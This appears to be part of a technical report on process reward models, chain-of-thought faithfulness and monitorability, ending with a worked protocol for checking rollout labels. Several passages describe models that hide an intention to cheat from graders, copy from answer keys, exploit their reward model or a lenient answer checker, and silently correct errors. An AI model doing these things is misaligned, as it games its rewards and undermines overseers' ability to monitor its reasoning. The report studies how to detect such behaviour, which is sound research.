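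If the reasoning doesn't lead to a correct prediction, the original model rewrites it to include an explicit statement that the cue influenced the answer, with up to ten attempts. Training then moves the model toward the successful versions and away from the failed ones. The model may still defer to professors, as long as its reasoning includes that statement.

The main measure is the geometric mean of two rates: how often the simulator detects a cue's influence when there is one, and how often it finds none when there is none. With gpt-oss-120b, this mean rose by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. On one set, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, detection rose from 12% to 87% with false alarms below 3%.

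Hase and Potts tested a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model on six kinds of cue that were absent from its training, and its score on these rose from 35% to 70%. They also trained a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, on general-knowledge questions and tested it on three other datasets, where its score rose by 28 to 47 points. To check whether the models' answers had simply become easier to guess, they ran a second simulator that saw the model's answer but not its reasoning. In the experiments with cues, this simulator's accuracy barely changed, so the improvement came from the model's reasoning.

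The evaluation has two other weaknesses. It uses the criterion that the model trained on, and in each experiment the simulator that supplied the reward also seems to have graded the test. The model could have learned phrasing that suits this particular simulator. That effect is limited because the simulator's predictions have to match the model's observed answer without the cue, so persuasive wording doesn't help if the prediction is wrong. A PRM's score is not checked against an observation in this way during reinforcement learning.

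The model can still raise the measure by changing its behaviour instead of its explanations. Hase and Potts gave five times the normal weight to examples where the reasoning changed the simulator's prediction, mostly cases where the cue had changed the answer. They warn that a higher weight can make the model more susceptible to cues, since an influenced answer with an honest explanation earns more reward than an uninfluenced one. They chose a factor of five because it kept susceptibility roughly constant in large models.

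The result was similar when another model wrote more varied alternative questions, for instance by swapping "most" for "least", though the gains were only a point or two. On two of four datasets, the simulator that saw only answers also improved, so the model had become more predictable but its reasoning was no more informative.

Other results show that the learned skill is narrow. Training with cues did not improve predictions for the varied questions, and training on the varied questions did not improve predictions with cues. With cues that argue against an option, such as a code comment marking it as incorrect, the large Qwen model's score rose only from 53% to 57%, even though it had trained on those cues and fitted the training examples perfectly. Hase and Potts would have missed this if they had tested only the kinds of cue that worked. Even a perfect score would show only that the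 admission "I will adjust my response" predicts what the model does, not that the admission played any part in producing the answer.

### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

OpenAI's stated practice is almost the opposite of training with a PRM. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes hiding the chain of thought, the model's written reasoning, from the automated graders that help set its rewards, so that the reasoning stays usable as evidence. If a grader penalises a model for writing that it intends to cheat, the model may stop writing it and cheat anyway.

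A PRM scores every step, so training against it puts pressure on what the model writes. The direction of that pressure depends on the PRM's labels. Suppose a model writes, "I will copy the number from the answer key." A PRM trained on correctness labels might score that step as unsound, which would discourage both the cheating and any mention of it. A PRM trained on rollouts would score the step highly because it leads to an accepted answer. That would encourage the cheating without discouraging the model from mentioning it.

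*VinePPO*, covered earlier, falls in between because it rewards individual steps without having a model judge their wording. On a literal reading, a developer could use it and still keep the reasoning hidden from every grader. The answers would still influence the reasoning indirectly, as in any training on outcomes.

Keeping graders from seeing a model's reasoning is evidently difficult in practice. OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen the chain of thought in some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models. The graders were language models that read transcripts and gave scores used in the reward. In Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the evidence on whether this had made the models' reasoning less useful for monitoring.

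OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now evaluates monitorability both during training and before deployment. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A developer who trains with a PRM has at least as much reason to run such a test, because the PRM directly rewards the text that a monitor would read.

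## Checks that use a different source of evidence

Human review is the most independent check on rollout labels, but also the most expensive. The other checks replace only part of the rollout procedure, so none is fully independent of the training labels.

### Human step labels

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses solutions that twelve open Qwen and Llama models wrote for problems from GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The models broke their text into paragraphs inconsistently, so a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model re-split each solution into steps of similar size. The final set has 1,700 solutions with right answers and 1,700 with wrong ones.

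Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics looked for the first wrong step in each solution and could consult a reference solution. Three people read each solution, and up to two more read it if they disagreed. The team kept a solution only if three people gave the same verdict, which excluded about 30% of solutions. This implies at least 14,500 expert readings for the benchmark. The exclusions probably removed many of the hardest judgements, so a PRM may do worse on errors that experts dispute than on the benchmark.

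The benchmark's 521 solutions that reach a right answer through a wrong step are the most useful for checking rollout labels. They make up 3.5% of the right-answer solutions on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The benchmark's average F1 score gives them little weight. A grader that found the first error in every wrong-answer solution and approved every right-answer solution would miss all 521 and still average about 89. The best model that Zheng and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o1-mini, scored 87.9 when prompted to check the steps. Developers should therefore report the detection rate on these 521 solutions separately.

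ProcessBench suits short solutions, and its own average five to nine steps. It labels only the first error because the status of later steps is often unclear. If a solution wrongly finds x = 2, the algebra that follows can be valid and still give a wrong answer. But a model trained to reason at length may write hundreds of steps, drop a bad idea and recover. A first-error label would then mark the abandoned idea and leave the later steps that the answer depends on unlabelled. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes ReasonFlux, a scheme for such solutions that scores both the individual steps and the overall strategy. However, the strategy score depends on a policy model, so it is less independent than a human label.

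### Steps verified by a tool

A mathematics program can check many steps much more cheaply than a human reader can. *GroundedPRM* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the Qwen one) combines such a program with tree search. From a chosen prefix, the policy writes three possible next steps and continues to an answer. The method turns each step along the way into a query for Wolfram Alpha, a computational mathematics service. In one example, a step gives x = 14, and it passes because Wolfram Alpha solves the underlying equations and gets the same value.

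A step that passes gets v = 1 and a step that fails gets v = −1. The final answer likewise gets F = 1 or F = −1. For a step i in a solution of T steps, the search computes

$$Q_i = v_i + \frac{1}{T-1-i}\sum_{j=i+1}^{T-1} d_j\,v_j + \beta F$$

where d_j is a weight on later steps and β is the weight on the final answer. The training label is the sign of the combined reward.

This label is not fully independent evidence about a step, because it also depends on what follows the step. Suppose d_j = 1 and β = 0.5. A step that fails the tool's check, followed only by steps that pass and a right answer, gets −1 + 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. The formula can therefore give a positive label to a mistake that is later repaired, just as rollouts can, although the team's later filtering for consistency may remove some of these cases. For a check, a developer should use the tool's verdict v alone.

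The resulting PRM scored 39.7 on ProcessBench after training on 40,000 examples, while *Math-Shepherd*'s published PRM scored 31.5 after training on 445,000. This gap overstates the benefit of the labels, partly because Zhang, Wu and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which already scored 32.6 in Zheng and colleagues' tests when prompted to find errors, with a vote over eight responses. Their PRM also writes an explanation before each verdict, and without the explanation it scored 28.8. A PRM trained on the same number of human-labelled examples scored 39.0.

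Training on the tool's verdicts alone gave 35.0, and adding final answers raised this to 39.7. Zhang, Wu and colleagues explain that the tool catches arithmetic errors but often misses deeper logical ones. A wrong plan carried out with perfect arithmetic would pass every query, while rollouts from it would often fail, so the two methods complement each other. Training on final answers alone scored 1.7, but this is a poor estimate of what rollout labels can do, since *Math-Shepherd*'s labels did far better.

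*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) describes labels that don't use the final answer. Each step lists its supporting facts, the rule it applies and its conclusion, and the label depends on whether the step is valid given its prefix. These labels measure step correctness as this report defines it, but the method requires reasoning in symbolic form.

### Blocking attention to a sentence

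Human labels and tools test whether a step is right. Bogdan and colleagues tested whether a step had any influence, using a method that samples no new text. They blocked all attention to one sentence so that the model could not draw on it directly, ran the model over the rest of the existing solution, and measured how much its predictions for each later token changed. The average change across a later sentence's tokens estimates the blocked sentence's direct effect on that sentence.

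The method runs one such pass per sentence, so it processes about 600,000 tokens for an average solution, compared with about 30 million for resampling. It requires access to the model's weights and assumes that blocking attention doesn't make the model behave abnormally.

To test that assumption, Bogdan and colleagues compared the results with the sentence-to-sentence effects they had measured by resampling. The two agreed better than chance in 19 of 20 solutions. The average Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and is 1 when they are identical, was 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.27). For sentences fewer than five apart, it was 0.34 (0.27 to 0.40).

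A correlation of 0.20 means the two rankings share about 4% of their variance, and 0.34 means about 12%. There is good reason to expect a low correlation, because blocking attention isolates direct effects, while resampling also includes effects that pass through other sentences. Resampling is also noisy. If the noise leaves its scores with a reliability of 0.25, a true correlation of 0.40 would appear as 0.20. However, the correlation may also overstate the agreement. For example, both measures may give higher values to nearby pairs, which would produce some correlation by itself.

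The result is decent evidence that resampling detects real dependencies between sentences on average, at least in one model on ten problems. It is too weak to justify using one method to confirm the other's result for a particular sentence. The comparison also covers only effects on later sentences, whereas a developer usually wants to explain the final answer.

### Reading importance from activations

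A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while processing text. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* (ICML 2026) reports that probes can predict resampling-based importance scores with many orders of magnitude less compute. It argues that this success suggests the scores reflect the model's computation rather than the measurement procedure.

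The argument about compute is sound, but the second argument is overstated. A successful probe does show that the scores aren't pure noise, since random errors can't be predicted from activations, but a probe can also learn to predict systematic errors. For instance, it could reproduce the KL divergence's upward bias early in a solution just by learning to recognise early sentences. A probe trained on resampling scores learns to predict the same quantity, including its faults, so agreement between the two is not independent evidence that the scores are accurate.

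In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) labeled steps by deleting them instead. They used the model's internal gradients to rank the steps of correct solutions by how strongly each affected later text, then deleted steps in that order. After each deletion, they forced the model to answer five times and required at least four correct answers. They also required that the remaining text not be too improbable under the model. They labeled steps with little influence "removable" and steps that could not be deleted without failing these requirements "important".

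Probes told the two groups of steps apart with at least 80% accuracy in five models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading only the text, reached at most 60%, where guessing gives 50%. The team left the steps between the two extremes unlabelled, which made the task easier. Ranking the steps by gradient also added little. Deleting in that order left 18% to 31% of the steps, while deleting in random order left 22% to 33% and did better in one of ten comparisons. Many different subsets of a solution are evidently enough to reach the answer, so whether a step counts as important depends partly on the order of deletion. The labels also use the same success criterion as rollouts, a correct final answer.

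Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured a step's importance using the probabilities that a model assigns to possible answers after each step. They found that models often settle on an answer in a single step, well before the reasoning ends. Using probes to stop there shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with negligible loss of accuracy. The measure needs no rollouts but, like forced answering, probably favours calculations over plans.

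Reading the text is a poor substitute for any of these measures. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, ran 50 rollouts from each step and looked for steps that changed the chance of reaching the model's own final answer by more than 10 percentage points. In one geometry solution, a step about a possible error in the setup did not change this chance, but a later step about a possible error in the coordinates of one point raised it from 52% to 94%.

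They then trained language models to find such steps from the text. On a scale where random ranking scores about 0.02, the trained models scored 0.28 to 0.30 on solutions with wrong final answers and 0.065 to 0.10 on solutions with correct ones. Sampling noise in the labels would limit even a perfect predictor to roughly 0.5 to 0.6. Human readers also work from the text, so their labels are good evidence of whether a step is correct but probably weak evidence of whether it mattered.

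### Planting flawed reasoning

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tests whether a model's answer follows from its stated reasoning. The paper uses "stance" to mean the answer that a passage supports. Its benchmark has 7,186 problems in seven areas, each paired with flawed reasoning that leads to a specific wrong answer. OpenAI's o3 wrote the flawed reasoning, GPT-5 screened it, and people reviewed a sample. The model answers each problem once normally and once with the flawed reasoning already in its chain of thought.

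A model counts as faithful on a problem if its normal output and its output after the planted flaw each keep the same stance throughout or explain any change. The planted flaw must also change the stance of either the reasoning or the answer.

In the pencil problem, the planted reasoning might lead to 47. A model that accepts this reasoning and answers 47 is faithful but wrong. One that keeps reasoning towards 47 and then answers 43 without explanation is unfaithful. A model that points out the flaw and returns to 43 also fails under the formula as written, because neither its stance nor its answer has changed. The score therefore mixes faithfulness with willingness to follow bad reasoning.

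Across twelve open models, 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful. In mathematics 28% of outputs were faithful, in code 24%, and in legal questions 70%. Models often corrected mathematical errors without saying so, which may be desirable even though the test penalises it. Accuracy and faithfulness were almost unrelated after adjustment for differences between models and tasks.

Adding reinforcement learning after supervised training, with rewards mainly for final answers and formatting, lowered faithfulness from 60% to 46% in MiMo-7B and from 61% to 51% in Olmo-3-7B. Rollout labels also reward steps for leading to right answers, so training on them could plausibly have a similar effect, but this experiment didn't include a process reward model.

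The test needs only two outputs per problem, plus calls to o3 to extract the stances. The extracted stances closely matched human judgements (F1 of 0.95). Unlike step labelling, the test measures whether the reasoning and the answer fit together. But like resampling, it still infers influence from a change after an intervention. Another model wrote that intervention, and Macar and colleagues found that models often respond differently to such text than to their own.

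### A worked protocol

The following protocol is for a developer who has trained a PRM on rollout labels and used it to train a policy. It is based on the findings above and in earlier sections. It is not a published standard, and its sample sizes are judgement calls.

The main constraint is the size of the difference that a given number of rollouts can detect. With n rollouts on each side, a success rate near 0.5, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the smallest detectable difference is about

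$$\Delta \approx \frac{2}{\sqrt{n}}$$

This gives 0.28 for the 50 rollouts that Du and colleagues used, 0.20 for 100 and 0.10 for 400.

The developer starts with 200 problems that are in neither the PRM's nor the policy's training data, and has the current policy attempt each one ten times. The rest of the procedure uses solutions from these attempts.

| Measurement | Prefixes × rollouts | Total | Smallest detectable difference |
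|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts at the problems | 200 × 10 | 2,000 | Not applicable |
| PRM score against fresh step value | 200 × 50 | 10,000 | 0.06 on average |
| Scan of ten whole solutions | 600 × 50 | 30,000 | 0.09 between stretches of ten steps |
| Retest of 20 steps with the policy | 40 × 400 | 16,000 | 0.10 per step |
| Retest with a second completer | 40 × 400 | 16,000 | 0.10 per step |
| Steps that people have judged, both completers | 240 × 50 | 12,000 | 26 points between groups |

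The total is 86,000 rollouts, less than 1% of the roughly 11 million needed for Sun and colleagues' training set. At the solution lengths in Bogdan and colleagues' experiment, that is about 185 million tokens.

**PRM fit.** The developer picks one random step from one solution to each problem, runs 50 rollouts from it and compares the success rate with the PRM's score. The 0.06 assumes that the gap between the two has a standard deviation of 0.3 across steps. If the PRM learned from hard labels based on eight rollouts, the developer has to compare its score with the chance that at least one of eight rollouts succeeds. An unbiased estimate of this is the chance that eight results drawn without replacement from the 50 include a success. With two successes in 50, the estimate is 0.30.

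Sampling steps at random finds few turning points. In Du and colleagues' main test data, only 1.8% of steps changed the chance of the final answer by more than 0.1, so 200 random steps would include about four. The developer therefore scans whole solutions, running rollouts from every step of one solution to each of ten problems that the policy solves 25% to 75% of the time. This covers about 600 steps if each solution has about 60.

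Du and colleagues point out that testing each step separately would give many false positives, so they fit the success rates with flat stretches separated by jumps, which pools the rollouts within each stretch. At 50 rollouts per step, two ten-step stretches have 500 rollouts each, enough to detect a jump of 0.09. Long-reasoning models can produce solutions with 500 steps or more, and scanning one 500-step solution would take 25,000 rollouts.

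The developer retests the 20 steps with the largest apparent changes in success rate, using 400 new rollouts from before each step and 400 from after it. The new rollouts remove the bias introduced by selecting the largest changes. After correcting for 20 tests, the smallest detectable change is 0.14. The developer also repeats the measurement with a second completer from another model family. A stronger model succeeds more often from any point in a solution, so the developer should compare the completers on the change across each step rather than on the success rate itself.

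The policy's rollouts from before the step can also be used to compare the step with alternatives, without further sampling. The developer separates the rollouts whose next step has a different meaning, then compares their success rate and full distribution of answers with those of the rollouts that keep the step. The smallest detectable difference in success rate is 0.12 if half of the 400 rollouts contain an alternative, and 0.23 if only a tenth do. The shuffling test described earlier shows whether a difference between the distributions could be due to chance.

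**Human labels.** Experts follow the ProcessBench procedure to find the first wrong step, if any, in solutions that reached the right answer. With the same 30% loss, keeping 200 solutions means starting with about 290 and paying for at least 860 readings. If 30% of the 200 are flawed, they provide 60 wrong steps to compare with 60 correct ones from similar positions in other solutions. Choosing harder problems would raise the share of flawed solutions. A step passes if at least half of its 50 rollouts succeed, so the pass rate of the wrong steps directly measures how often the training estimator accepts a wrong step.

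The PRM should also score the ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer, which requires no rollouts. Of these, 521 contain a reasoning error and can be used to estimate the PRM's detection rate to within about four percentage points. The other 1,179 are sound, and the PRM's scores on them show whether it achieves that rate by rejecting everything.

### Reading the results

The table lists what the main patterns for a single step likely mean. "High" and "low" for the PRM refer to the same scale as the rollouts.

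| PRM | Policy's rollouts | Second completer | Experts | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low | Wrong | The policy gets around this error, and the PRM learned to approve it |
| High | High | High | Wrong | Both models get around the error, so more rollouts won't expose it |
| High | Low | Low | Either | The PRM is out of date, or the policy is exploiting it |
| Low | High | High | Correct | The PRM misjudges the new policy's solutions |
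| Low | Low | Low | Correct | The step is sound but the rest of the problem is hard |
| High | High | High | Correct | The step is probably sound and leaves a good chance of success |

The first row may also reflect a second completer that is weak or handles unfamiliar text badly. The 60 correct steps help to distinguish these explanations. If the second completer fails as often from the correct steps as from the wrong ones, its low value is weak evidence about the error.

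When the distribution of answers shifts but the success rate doesn't, the developer should look for a hint or a habit that favours one wrong answer. When the success rate is high at every prefix, including the bare problem, the answer was largely settled before the reasoning began. Du and colleagues saw something similar when they added a misleading cue to 100 questions about moral judgements: the share of responses with at least one step that changed the chance of the final answer by more than 0.1 fell from 58% to 15%. Experts might approve every sentence of such a response even though none of the sentences would explain the answer.

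The same answer checker still grades every rollout in the protocol, so a policy that produces faulty answers the checker accepts will look good in every column except the experts'. Reading the final answers of 100 randomly chosen successful rollouts is a quick safeguard. If none is faulty, the true share of faulty answers among successful rollouts is probably below 3%.
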